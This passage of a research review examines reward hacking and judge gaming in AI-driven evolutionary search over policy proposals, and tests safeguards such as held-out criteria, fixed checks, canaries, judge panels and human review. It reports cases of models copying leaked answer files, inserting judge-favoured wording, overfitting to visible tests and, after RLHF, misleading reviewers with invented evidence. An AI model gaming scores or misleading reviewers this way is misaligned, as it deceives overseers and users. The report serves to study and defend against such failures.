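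In the tax example, a fault in the data had labelled one contract as compliant even though it lacked clauses that the law requires. The reviewing model correctly flagged the missing clauses and lost a point. Because of that lost point, the optimiser removed the rules that had led the model to look for such clauses. A person reading that contract's score would have seen one wrong number, but the search made the model worse at reviewing every contract that lacked such clauses.

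The keyword example is the clearest case of gaming. The reviewing model had to explain why a clause broke the rules, and a judge compared its explanation with a human reviewer's. One mutation added an instruction to begin each explanation with a fixed passage in vocabulary the judge favoured. Wahi reports that the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0% while the model's precision in finding faulty clauses did not change, though he gives no figures for the precision. His compliance tests had at most 19 cases each, so if the pass rates come from one of them, 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13. The second rate can't be out of 13, so the two seem to cover different sets of cases. An increase this large is unlikely to be chance, even with so few cases, but its exact size is unreliable.

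In another test, the models could open files, some of which contained the expected answers from earlier runs, and they copied those answers. They passed all 47 cases in a test of contract analysis, but the same prompt passed only 32 (68.1%) after Wahi removed the files and the tools. In six such tests, runs with the leak always scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. Wahi discovered the leak because the models passed a case that was accidentally faulty and that no honest answer could pass, and later used such a case deliberately as a check.

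Wahi also tried to fix the judge of software quality by rewriting its instructions. Four rounds of stricter definitions and extra rules did not improve its agreement with the reference scores. Agreement then rose to 51.9% when the judge had to give its reasons before its score. Wahi calls this the most effective change, but he measures the gain from a low of 42.6%. The new prompt matched 28 of the 54 reference scores exactly and the original matched 25, a difference that could easily be chance. The new prompt had reached 80% on the 15 items used for tuning. If those 15 are among the 54, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

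All of this is Wahi's account of his own systems, and readers can't check it because the systems and data are internal. Every model came from a single family, each pass rate came from one run, and most of the tests had fewer than 20 cases. A model rather than a person produced 39 of the 54 reference scores for software quality. Wahi also uses the failures to argue for his own design, though he is frank about its weaknesses. He collected the failures as he came across them, so the list can't show how common each one is. In the run he documents in most detail, with 100 contracts, nothing went wrong, and he describes that as the ordinary case.

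### What a policy search could reproduce

A model can copy stored answers only if it has access to files. The crossover and mutation steps in a policy search don't require that access, because the model only needs to receive proposals as text and return new ones. Web access creates a similar risk even without gaming, since the matches in the Policy Synth election study could have come entirely from the web search.

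Adopting the judge's vocabulary requires no tools, and a policy search is more vulnerable to this kind of gaming than Wahi's system was. His test also measured whether the model had flagged the right clause, so he could tell that only the wording had improved. A policy search has no second measure like this. If its judge gives credit for terms such as "evidence-based" or "equitable", a mutation can raise the score by adding both words without changing the policy.

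A policy search could also learn to hide weaknesses, as models did in the word-chain task. For example, a proposal for a congestion charge might include a warning that traffic could shift to the ring road. If the judge lowers the proposal's score for that warning, a mutation that deletes it will score higher, and the officials who read the final proposals won't see a warning they need. Policy Synth partly guards against this, because its judge reads a con that a model writes separately. But a model that writes cons from the proposal's text may overlook a problem that the text no longer mentions.

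When a rubric contains a threshold, proposals are likely to evolve to clear it by an excessive margin. Suppose proposals earn a point if they cost less than $10 million. A $9 million plan qualifies, but the judge may withhold the point if the estimate looks doubtful, so $2 million plans will survive more reliably. The search would drift towards small measures although nobody asked for them. Repeated rewriting could also make proposals several times longer without improving them, by adding provisions such as reporting duties and advisory boards.

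Errors in the data would be hard to notice. In Barnett's search, a single 4 typed by mistake among the experts' cost ratings could remove a viable measure from every candidate. The winning sets would still look sensible, so a reader would have no reason to ask about the missing measure.

Faulty scoring code can reward bad proposals, whatever tools the model has. Suppose a program that uses Elo ratings counts every vote it can't read as a tie. With a K-factor of 32, a proposal rated 900 that ties with one rated 1,100 gains about 8 points. A weak proposal so muddled that the judge gives no readable answer would then climb towards the average rating, passing clearer proposals that lost their votes fairly.

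## Held-out criteria, fixed checks and panels of judges

The score that guides a search can't reveal faults like these, because each of them raises the score. Users need evidence from measures the search has not optimised, and rules that a high score can't override. Nobody seems to have tested such safeguards in a search over policy proposals, so the table gives the closest test of each.

| Safeguard | Closest test so far |
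|---|---|
| New cases | Evolutionary loop (graphics programs) |
| A second judge | Repeated prompt rewriting, and training |
| A held-out criterion | Evolutionary loop (robot programs) |
| Fixed checks | Loop that mutates one prompt, with no comparison run |
| Constraints written by a model | Evolutionary loop, one round at a time |
| Canaries | Loop that mutates one prompt, with one detection |
| Panels of judges | Repeated prompt rewriting, and best-of-n |
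| Penalties for disagreement | Training and best-of-n only |
| Re-scoring winners | Proposed, with a calculation |
| Caps on generations | Evolutionary loop (programs) |

### New cases

A case is one instance of the problem, such as one past vote when testing a budgeting rule or one exam question when testing a prompt. Scoring the winner on new cases shows whether it works beyond the cases used in the search.

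Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had three current models write programs for Apple's graphics chips. The search loop kept one program at a time and replaced it only when a revision ran faster on a few visible configurations. After the search, each winner ran once on a hidden configuration the loop had never measured. Of the 53 winners that were at least 5% faster than the original on the visible configurations, 16 (30%) fell below that margin on the hidden one or gave wrong results.

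Nine of the 16 programs had been tuned so narrowly to the visible configurations that they ran slow code on others, although nobody had asked the models to cheat. One ran 8.1 times as fast as the original on the visible configurations but 10% slower than the original on the hidden one. Three other programs used a strategy that suited only the visible data, two gave wrong answers in code that the search had never run, and two had reached the limits of the chip.

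The task description must not reveal the hidden case. Three descriptions did so by accident, and four winning programs contained code written specially for that case. When Gallego removed the disclosures and repeated the searches, all four pieces of special code disappeared. One program's speed on the hidden case then fell from 2.3 times the original's to 0.7 times.

A proposal for one city has few obvious cases to test it on. Barnett's search scores each set of measures on three stories, so it could hold out further stories about the same harm. A judge could also assess a congestion charge in a year of high fuel prices, or during roadworks on the ring road. However, new cases don't reveal a bias that the judge applies to every case, as Wahi points out in his comparison of defences. For example, a judge that gives higher scores to proposals that use the term "evidence-based" will do so in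 all the stories.

### A second judge

A second judge can reveal errors that only the first one makes. In the medical training experiment described earlier, scores from the stronger judge fell while those from the training judge kept rising. Yang and colleagues also tracked the share of criteria that the training judge marked as met but the stronger judge rejected. In a policy search, breaking this share down by criterion would show which criteria the first judge marks as met too easily.

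*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a panel of three models from different companies as a reference, and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree that it is. Individually, the models scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 for agreement with human graders, about as high as human graders score with one another. The panel and the training judge apply the same rubric, so any gap between their scores must come from their verdicts, and the panel can't detect anything the rubric leaves out.

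### Criteria that the search never uses

Users need to hold out whole criteria to find out what a rubric has missed. *MEMENTO* (Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that does something close to this while evolving programs that control a simulated robot. In one task, a robot arm has to move a tower of four cubes to another container without putting a larger cube on a smaller one, which takes at least 15 moves.

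A scoring program gives partial credit for progress, and the search uses only this fitness score and the accompanying feedback. A separate rule records whether the robot finished the task. The results for the tower task, averaged over three runs, show why this success rate is worth recording. The researchers adapted Eureka and REvolve, two earlier evolutionary methods, to the same task.

| Method | Fitness score | Success rate |
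|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.45 | 0 |
| MEMENTO without crossover | 0.55 | 0 |
| REvolve | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| MEMENTO | 0.99 | 0.97 |

None of those programs ever finished the task, though a fitness of 0.55 alone could suggest that the search was halfway to a solution. Across 54 pairs of fitness and success, the correlation was 0.92 for the tower and 0.87 for a household task. Sygkounas and colleagues take this as evidence that fitness predicts success well. But the pairs include successive generations of the same runs and many weak programs, so the correlations mostly show that fitness separates bad programs from good ones, which is easier than ranking two good ones.

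The study also tested programs on cases held out from evolution. In the household task, programs evolved in three kitchens succeeded in all three and in 78% of tests in 26 unfamiliar kitchens. Programs evolved in a single kitchen worked in only two or three of the 29 kitchens, including the one they had evolved in.

No rule can check whether a proposed congestion charge would succeed, so a held-out criterion for policy is usually another question for a judge or a person. If the city holds out its most important question, the search won't work on it, but the answer to a trivial question hardly matters. One compromise is to hold out a more concrete version of a criterion the search uses. For example, the search could use "Does the proposal give drivers another way to travel?" while the city holds out "Could a nurse whose shift starts at six use it?"

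### How a held-out measure wears out

A held-out measure stays independent only while its results don't affect the search. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a prompt on the same 19 held-out cases and keeps the version that does best. If every version has a true pass rate of 70% and their results vary independently, the chosen one will pass about 88% of the cases on average. The extra 18 points come from luck that the team selected for, even though the models never had access to the cases.

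Gallego shows that, in general, if a search receives k yes-or-no answers about its candidates from a pool of N cases, the score on that pool can be inflated by an amount that grows with √(k/N). Using four times as many cases therefore halves the possible inflation for the same number of answers. This is the worst case, in which the program proposing candidates exploits every answer.

Wahi splits his test cases once, before the search starts, and lets the optimising models see only the training part. The program that runs the search reads only the overall pass rate on the held-out part, not the individual failures. This slows overfitting to the held-out cases, but they still influence the result if the pass rate is used to decide when to stop. In his largest test, with 100 contracts, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training contracts and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out ones.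 Wahi considers this his only defensible evidence of general improvement, but the held-out gain amounts to just two contracts. His other held-out sets had only four to eight cases, and he treats them only as warnings of possible problems.

A search that uses held-out results along the way needs a separate final set that nobody uses until the end. If the final result is disappointing and the team revises the search, that set has become part of development, and the next attempt needs a new one.

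### Fixed checks and hard constraints

A judge can overlook a broken rule in a proposal it rates highly. A fixed check is a rule that ordinary code applies the same way every time, regardless of the judge's score. Wahi built his prompt optimiser around such checks after the failures in his earlier systems. Code first rejects any edit that adds more than one example, changes more than two instructions, tells the model to open files or search the web, or breaks the output format. A model called the Teacher then reviews the edits that pass, but can't overrule the code's rejections. If the Teacher approves an edit, the program applies it, reruns the tests and reverses the edit if the pass rate falls.

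Wahi counts 13 interventions by the checks in about 50 rounds. Six of them reversed edits that had lowered the pass rate, three blocked instructions to use tools, and two blocked extra examples. The other two dealt with a rubric that had been replaced by a placeholder and a suspicious pass on an impossible test case. The count probably overstates how much the checks helped. The model writing the edits was allowed to add three examples, but the code accepted only one, so the two blocked edits may have been harmless. Wahi also writes elsewhere that a person, not the code, caught the placeholder. He didn't run the optimiser without the checks, so their effect on the final prompts is unknown.

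The Teacher had approved all six edits that the program later reversed, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Running the prompts revealed damage that the Teacher had missed when reading the edits. A policy search can't try out a policy and reverse it within hours, so it would lack the safeguard that accounted for nearly half of the interventions.

Some failures have no fixed check. One of Wahi's judges rated a stray semicolon a more serious fault than an illegal three-year contract term, and he lists this kind of error as an open problem. The scan for instructions to use tools finds only the phrasings on its list. The model that writes the edits gets up to three attempts and retains the Teacher's objections, so it may learn to satisfy the Teacher instead of fixing the prompt.

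In a policy search, code could enforce a length limit, remove measures that experts have ruled nonviable, and discard unreadable votes instead of counting them as ties. It could also compare a proposal's stated cost with the budget, but that comparison wouldn't show whether the estimate was honest.

These are hard constraints, which remove a candidate outright. The alternative is to subtract a penalty from the score:

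objective = score − w × penalty

If breaking a rule raises the score by 3 points and carries a penalty of 1, multiplied by a weight w, breaking it still raises the total whenever w is below 3. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of Google's evolutionary coding system AlphaEvolve, warns of this problem. It recommends a much larger w and, if that fails, an instruction that solutions violating the constraint are invalid regardless of score, which removes the need to guess w.

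When a search raises one part of the score and neglects the rest, the guide also suggests lowering that part's weight, which may take two or three trial runs. This is risky for policy, where the weights are supposed to express what the city wants. If proposals score well on cost by exploiting a flaw in the criterion, it would be better to fix the criterion than to lower its weight.

Google Cloud's guide also recommends hiding the scoring code from the model, running each evolved program twice to check that the results match, and testing the winners on held-out data. It recommends fixed random seeds to make scoring repeatable, but with an AI judge, a fixed seed could make a lucky score permanent. Google Cloud gives no measurements of how well any of this works.

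Limiting what each mutation may change can also help. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a study of AI-driven research on computer systems, reports that reward hacking was more frequent and subtler when a model could rewrite whole files than when it made small edits, so it recommends small edits. A policy search could let each mutation change only one clause, which would make each change easy to review. But even a one-word edit, such as deleting "not", can reverse a proposal.

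### Constraints written by a model

People can't list every side effect in advance. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a model do part of this work by writing three to five constraints, such as "do not delete protected files", before a task starts. The model then writes several candidate answers or actions, and one round of crossover and mutation adds more. GPT-4o picks the candidate that best balances effectiveness and safety. If every candidate breaks a constraint, the system stops without acting.

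In one test, models repeatedly revised tweets to get more engagement. With GPT-4, the tweets became more toxic in 76% of runs without protection and in 37% with LCO. The constraints alone reduced this to 42% and evolution alone to 61%, so most of the benefit came from writing down the constraints. In a second test, where GPT-4 used simulated tools, the share of runs with unsafe behaviour fell from 22.2% to 7.0%, while a rating of helpfulness fell from 7.57 to 7.28.

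These results need some caution. Another table in the paper gives the rate of unsafe behaviour with LCO as 0.7%, not 7.0%, with no explanation for the difference. For two of the four models, the simpler method of instructing the model to put safety first limited toxicity better than LCO did. The search also selected tweets for low toxicity scores, so lower toxicity isn't an independent sign of success. In the second test, GPT models both chose the actions and graded them.

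Before a policy search, a model could propose constraints such as "must not lengthen journeys for disabled passengers", and officials could correct the list. But if a model also decides whether a proposal complies, the constraint isn't a fixed check. A mutation could pass by adding a reassuring phrase, as proposal F did for low-income residents.

### Canaries

A canary is a test item that only a faulty or leaked scoring process would pass. Wahi's first canary was a case with an accidental error in its answer key, which treated an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. It exposed models that were copying stored answers. He now recommends planting one impossible case in every test and investigating any perfect score.

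That case led to the only detection he reports, and he gives no false-alarm rate. In his comparison of defences, Wahi notes that a selective exploit could avoid the canary and that an unrelated bug could set it off. He also advises keeping canaries out of the main score, because including them would reward the search for passing them.

A policy search could use two kinds of canary. The first is a criterion that no honest proposal can meet, such as agreement with a council report that doesn't exist. Any "yes" would show that the judge marks criteria as met without checking them. The second is a planted proposal full of words like "equitable" and "evidence-based" but with no actual measure in it. If it scores higher than ordinary proposals, the judge is rewarding vocabulary. Wahi's kind of canary would miss this problem, because using words that the judge rewards doesn't help a proposal pass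 an impossible case.

### Panels of judges

If judges make different mistakes, averaging their scores cancels many of them. The benefit depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. For J judges with equally large errors and an average correlation of ρ, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the number of independent judges that would be equally accurate:

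effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. Two recent measurements suggest that this limit is low. The last column applies the formula to an infinitely large panel with the same correlation.

| Study | Judges | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
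| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

In the first study, all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected to happen less than once. In the second study, changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

A panel still improves on a single judge. In the earlier example, where quality and a judge's error vary equally, half of the winner's lead was real. With a panel equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, the share would be 78%, compared with 91% for ten truly independent judges. But these correlations come from ordinary test items, whereas a search favours proposals that the whole panel overrates, so the panel may help less by the end of the search. In the experiment with Swiss law exams, evolving a prompt to raise the lowest score from a group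 of judges barely raised that score.

Some systems also penalise candidates on which the judges disagree. Suppose one proposal gets 9, 9 and 3, and another gets 7, 7 and 6. The first has the higher average, 7.0 against 6.7, but if the program subtracts half the standard deviation, the second scores higher, 6.4 against 5.6. The penalty reduces the gain from exploiting one judge, but it also counts against a good proposal that is merely controversial. The closest measured evidence of a benefit comes from STAR-GRPO, the training method that gives less weight to poorly supported scores, which earned better ratings from an independent judge.

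Afrin and Shihab prove that disagreement between judges can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge gives an undeserved point to proposals described as "community-led", the scores are the same as if those proposals really were one point better. No analysis of the scores can tell these cases apart, so users need evidence from outside the panel. A single stronger judge isn't quite enough, because its mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside measures that err in different ways, such as an exact test and a separate judge.

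They also show that, under their assumptions, the upper limit on how much the winner's score is expected to overstate its quality grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Going from 10 candidates to 200 raises this limit by about half. For a search that learns from earlier scores, the limit holds only if the judges' errors stay as well behaved on later candidates as they were at the start, and gaming would break that assumption.

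### Re-scoring winners and limiting generations

Re-scoring the best candidates takes few extra scorings and makes a win by luck less likely. In the earlier example with 200 candidates, a single round of scoring gave a winner about 1.9 standard deviations better than average. If the program then scores the top ten four more times each and picks the highest average of all five scores, the winner is about 2.4 standard deviations better than average. This takes 240 scorings in total, while scoring all 200 candidates four times takes 800 and gives 2.5. The gain in practice would probably be much smaller, because current judges repeat more than 90% of their verdicts. Re-scoring by the same judge also doesn't reduce bias.

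A cap on generations limits both random and systematic errors because it gives selection less time to find them. On one of the tasks that Oved and colleagues tested in evolutionary loops, the best number of steps was well below the number common in practice, so starting new runs would have been a better use of the budget. This is evidence that the extra steps were wasted, but not that they did harm. The best length differed between tasks and methods, and nobody can know the right cap for a policy search in advance.

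Wahi's system stops when the training pass rate hasn't improved for three rounds. This saves money but doesn't catch over-optimisation, because the visible score is still rising when that happens. In three of Gallego's runs, visible and hidden performance rose together until the program became specialised to the visible configurations. Hidden performance then fell while visible performance kept improving, so only a measure outside the search could have shown when to stop.

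### A worked run

Suppose a city evolves a population of 20 proposals to reduce rush-hour congestion and has ten yes-or-no criteria. The search uses seven: whether the proposal names a responsible body, a source of money, a start date, a way to measure results, the effect on low-income residents, the legal power to act, and the cost. The city holds out the other three: whether the proposal gives drivers a reason to travel differently, whether it deals with traffic that moves to other roads, and whether the city's current staff could carry it out.

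Every second generation, a different model scores the population on the held-out criteria. No model that writes or selects proposals receives these scores. All the numbers are invented.

| Generation | Visible score (out of 7) | Held-out score (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 6.8 | 1.3 |
| 14 | 6.9 | 1.2 |

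The city decided in advance to stop once the held-out score was at least 0.5 below its peak at two checks in a row, and then to return to the generation with the peak score. The score is that low at generations 10 and 12, so the city stops at generation 12 and goes back to generation 6. The last row shows what would have happened if it had continued.

The rule does not count the dip at generation 8 because it means very little. Each held-out average is based on 60 answers, and chance alone would typically move it by about 0.2, or more if the proposals are closely related.

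Selecting by the visible score alone would have led to generation 14, whose held-out score is barely better than the initial population's. A typical winner from that generation might read: "From March the roads department will use its existing legal powers and $300,000 from parking fees to retime the lights on the ring road, with full regard for low-income residents, and publish a monthly traffic count." This proposal meets all seven visible criteria but only one of the three held-out criteria, which it meets because the present staff could do the work.

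A good proposal from generation 6 might charge drivers $5, spend the money on frequent buses with half fares for low-income residents, and retime the ring road's lights for the diverted traffic. It has a start date, a cost and a monthly count, but doesn't mention the legal power to charge, so it scores 6 on the visible criteria. It scores 2 on the held-out criteria because the city would have to hire bus drivers. An official could look up the legal power in an afternoon, whereas fixing the proposal from generation 14 would require a different policy.

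If the city cared equally about all ten criteria, it might prefer generation 8, which has the highest total (8.3, against 7.9 for generation 6). But points gained on the visible criteria late in a search are the most likely to reflect the judge's errors, so generation 6 is safer. The city could reasonably consider proposals from both.

It shouldn't report 2.1 as the quality of the generation it chose. That generation was chosen for having the highest held-out score of the seven, so the figure is probably a little too high. The three criteria have now influenced the choice, so the final check has to come from something that played no part in it, such as people who have seen neither the scores nor the criteria.

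## Human review of evolved proposals

People can also act long before the final check. They can intervene in a search over policy proposals at four points.

| Where people act | What they can catch | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the criteria | A goal that the search would otherwise ignore | Ways to satisfy a criterion in words only, which may not appear until the search finds them |
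| Rating candidates during the search | Proposals that a model overrates | Problems that don't show on the page |
| Correcting the instructions for crossover and mutation | Mistakes that recur in many candidates | Errors in the scoring |
| Reviewing the final list | Empty, illegal or unaffordable proposals | Good proposals that the search dropped earlier |

Policy Synth accepts human input at several of these points, and Barnett and colleagues suggest consulting experts and the public in stages. Neither project has measured how much such input improves the proposals.

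### People as the fitness function

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) used human evaluators for all the scoring in a search for better ways to train a simulated car. Each candidate is a reward function, a short program that gives the car points for things like smooth steering. A learning program then practises driving to earn as many points as it can. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions in each of seven generations, using mutation and crossover. Evaluators watched pairs of 30- to 40-second driving clips and chose the better one or declared a tie. They also ticked boxes to show what was good or bad about the driving. The votes were converted into Elo ratings, which served as the fitness scores, and GPT-4 used the tick-box feedback when it revised a candidate.

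Ten evaluators per generation each judged 20 pairs, for a total of 1,400 comparisons. A new group then compared the best car from each method with the others and with a human driver. The human driver got an Elo rating of 1,586 and the evolved car 1,575, so people would be expected to prefer the evolved car to the human driver 48% of the time. The car from a version of the search with a computed score and automatic feedback got 1,529, and the car from a reward function designed by experts got 1,397.

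The search with human evaluators also beat the automatic version on the computed score, although only the automatic version was optimising it. The automatic version had neither votes nor comments, so this comparison can't show which of the two helped. The results come from only two runs.

The near-tie with the human driver is weak evidence of how well the car would drive in harder conditions. When Hazra and colleagues used the evolved reward function to train a car in heavier traffic, the car lasted an average of 135 steps out of 1,000, while the human driver completed all 1,000. An evaluator can't see this in a 30-second clip of good driving on quieter roads. Someone who reads a proposal for a congestion charge has a similar problem, because the text doesn't show what happens once drivers respond.

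Human scoring is also slow. Watching 1,400 pairs of clips takes about 27 hours. At 250 words a minute, reading 1,400 pairs of 500-word proposals would take about 93 hours, not counting the time needed to judge them. The ratings would still be rough. With 200 votes for 16 new candidates, each appears in at most 25 votes on average, so its share of wins has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

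Fatigue also limits human review. Hazra and colleagues chose comparisons partly because people who give absolute ratings have to keep adjusting their scale as the candidates improve. But comparisons are tiring too. Reading 20 pairs of proposals would take a person 80 minutes. Proposals late in a search tend to be similar, so that stage would be the most repetitive and also require the closest reading.

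### Correcting the crossover and mutation instructions

When a person corrects the instructions for crossover or mutation, the change affects every later candidate, so an hour of this may achieve more than an hour of voting. *A Toolbox for Improving Evolutionary Prompt Search* (Grießhaber, Kimmich and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this approach on prompts for ten language tasks, such as classifying reviews and summarising conversations. The researchers read the model's output at each step, looked for mistakes, and rewrote the instructions or the accompanying examples. A program scored the evolved prompts on labelled data.

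One round of corrections to a genetic algorithm raised the final score by 0.75% on average, although scores fell slightly on two of the ten tasks. Corrections to differential evolution, a related method with more complicated instructions, raised its score by 1.11% after one round and 1.67% after two. The gains are small, and the researchers acknowledge that results on individual tasks vary by chance.

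An AI judge that checked whether each output followed its instructions helped the genetic algorithm about as much as the human corrections did, with gains of 0.65 to 0.97%. Grießhaber and colleagues also had people correct the outputs that the judge rejected, but this didn't help consistently, and they left those results out of the paper. The model that wrote the prompts had only 8 billion parameters, and current models probably make fewer of the mistakes that people were correcting.

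People could correct more serious faults in a policy search. Someone who saw Policy Synth turn an open-data proposal into a whistleblower programme could tell the model to keep the parent's main measure. In the worked example, an instruction to change what the policy does, and not only its description, might have prevented proposal F. But if a phrase that changed only the description got through, the judge would still reward it.

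### Whether reviewers notice text selected for its appeal

Reviewers of the final list see only proposals that the AI model scored highly. If the reviewers are impressed by the same qualities that raise the model's scores, they will approve proposals that it overrated.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people spot errors in text optimised for approval, using two tasks for which the researchers knew the right answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that score well on an estimate of human approval. In one task, 35 reviewers had three minutes to decide whether a model had answered a question about a long passage correctly. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run their own tests.

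| Task and training score | Wrong verdicts, before training | Wrong verdicts, after | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, score based on people's verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, score based on chatbot users' preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, score based on two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

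Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first row, reviewers chose between two answers and were right less than half the time.

The outputs became harder to judge after the model was trained. It invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote. The reviewers don't seem to have become careless. Those who read passages used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote more tests. When the researchers trained a model for correctness instead, it misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed training score caused most of the problem.

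Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help, because a majority vote makes the more common verdict even more common. Suppose three people judge independently and the majority decides. If each approves 41% of wrong answers, the majority approves 37%, but if each approves 65%, the majority approves 72%.

These error rates may not apply to policy proposals. The models had about 7 billion parameters, the reviewers had only minutes, and training changes a model more directly than selecting among its outputs does. Policy reviewers would have more time, but they couldn't find the right answer in a passage or run a test.

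Research ideas are closer to policy proposals, because experts can judge them first on paper and then by their results. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some from experts and some from a model. According to a summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the model's ideas came from a system that generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic and ranked ideas in a tournament. The system used a judge to select ideas but did not combine them through crossover.

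Blind reviewers initially rated the model's ideas higher for expected effectiveness, at 6.00 against 4.83 for the experts' ideas. After researchers had spent roughly 100 hours on each idea, the model's ideas scored 4.13 and the experts' scored 4.78. That final difference could be due to chance, but the model's scores fell significantly more than the experts' did. Reviewers apply stricter standards once there are results, but that should lower both groups' scores, and the experts' fell by only 0.05. The reviewers' initial scores were about right for the experts' ideas and too optimistic for the model's.

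The study doesn't show whether selection caused this. Ideas that the tournament ranked low might have been just as overrated, in which case the cause would be how models write. Either way, experts reviewing a mix of human and model proposals might prefer the model's for advantages that disappear when the proposals are carried out.

### Persuasion in conversation and on the page

Newer models can be very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people chat about political issues with an AI model or a human persuader. The AI models shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI model increased the average donation by about 21 pence compared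 with an unrelated conversation, while talking to a professional canvasser increased it by about 7 pence.

Much of the models' advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims they made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human message lengths and speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. People also hardly noticed false claims, as their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

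This doesn't show that officials would be misled by a written proposal. The researchers had told the models to persuade, and the models could answer each person's objections, which a document can't do. The participants were members of the public giving their opinions, not reviewers comparing options or checking facts. The effect also fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

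The experiment gives a reason to worry about proposals that grow during a search. If more claims make a text more convincing whether or not they are true, added provisions could raise a proposal's ratings from human reviewers as well as its score from the AI judge. Policy Synth's mutation prompt includes an instruction to frame proposals to convince politicians. Giving all proposals the same length limit would reduce the advantage of longer ones, but Hackenburg and colleagues limited length and speed together, so the effect of length alone is unknown.

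### Simulated citizens and experts as reviewers

Reviewers' time is scarce, so a city might ask models to play residents. In *Conditional Endorsement*, Das, Leduc and Guha (2026) had GPT-5 mini play 3,200 Canadian adults, using profiles from a survey of adult skills. Each simulated person rated 20 policies from Canada's 2026 AI strategy on a six-point scale.

Of the support ratings, 99.5% were in the upper half of the scale, and the share was at least 95% for every policy. Using such ratings as a fitness score would therefore give a search very little information about which policies people prefer. Only 35.9% of the effectiveness ratings were in the upper half, but that question asked whether a policy would improve adults' understanding of AI, so policies on health research scored poorly.

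Das and colleagues don't present the ratings as estimates of public opinion, and they did not compare them with ratings from real Canadians. The near-unanimous support is hard to believe, since the researchers also mention public doubts about whether the strategy would benefit ordinary people. The model's tendency to agree may partly explain this support. When the researchers paired simulated people with opposing ratings, the second speaker began by agreeing in 91.6% of the conversations.

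The simulated people's objections were more useful than their ratings. For example, those who had never used a digital device asked for paper forms and staffed telephone lines. A city could ask real residents whether such objections matter, then turn the ones that do into criteria.

*Benchmarking LLMs for Community Governance Simulation with Life-history Narratives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated residents with real ones. The researchers interviewed 92 people from one urban community for about two hours each, and used 60 of them to test 18 models on questions about topics such as parking and paying for lifts. The models could read a resident's life story and up to ten of that person's other answers. The best model gave the same answer as the resident 49.7% of the time, and a small model trained on the interviews reached 51.6%, compared with about 21% expected by chance.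 Larger models were no better than smaller ones.

A different study, which Das and colleagues cite, was more encouraging. It simulated 1,052 people, and the simulations matched their survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Chen and colleagues interviewed each resident only once, so nobody knows how often the residents would have repeated their answers. A city may also care more about the average opinion than about individual opinions, and random errors partly cancel in an average, although a general tendency to approve of everything does not.

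Models aren't reliable substitutes for expert reviewers. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that models reviewing scientific papers focus more on technical validity and less on novelty than experts do. A policy search that used such reviewers could favour careful versions of familiar ideas.

### Designing the review

Several of these experiments used blind review, but only to make comparisons fair. Wen and colleagues didn't tell reviewers whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and reviewers still made more mistakes when judging the answers from after training. Blinding can show whether people prefer evolved proposals, but it doesn't protect them from being misled. Using new people for the final comparison, as Hazra and colleagues did, at least keeps the evaluators who guided the search from judging its results.

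The rest of this design is a suggestion that nobody seems to have tested on evolved policies. A city could start with the blind comparison of evolved and fresh proposals suggested earlier for Policy Synth, with every proposal in the same format and within the same length limit. The comparison should also include proposals that the judge scored low, because reviewers who see only the top of the ranking can't discover that the judge rejected better ideas.

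The sample has to be large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance. Suppose reviewers take forward seven of ten high-scored proposals and three of ten low-scored ones. If the judge's scores were unrelated to the reviewers' opinions, a gap at least this large would still occur about 18% of the time. If reviewers took forward 21 of 30 high-scored proposals and 9 of 30 low-scored ones, that chance would be below 1%. Reading sixty 500-word proposals takes two hours, far less than the 93 hours people would need to guide the whole search.

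Reviewers also need time to check facts, since invented evidence misled people in Wen's experiment. The city could ask someone to verify the claim each proposal most depends on, such as that parking fees bring in $300,000. A small trial would be a stronger check, because the overrated research ideas lost their lead only when people carried them out.

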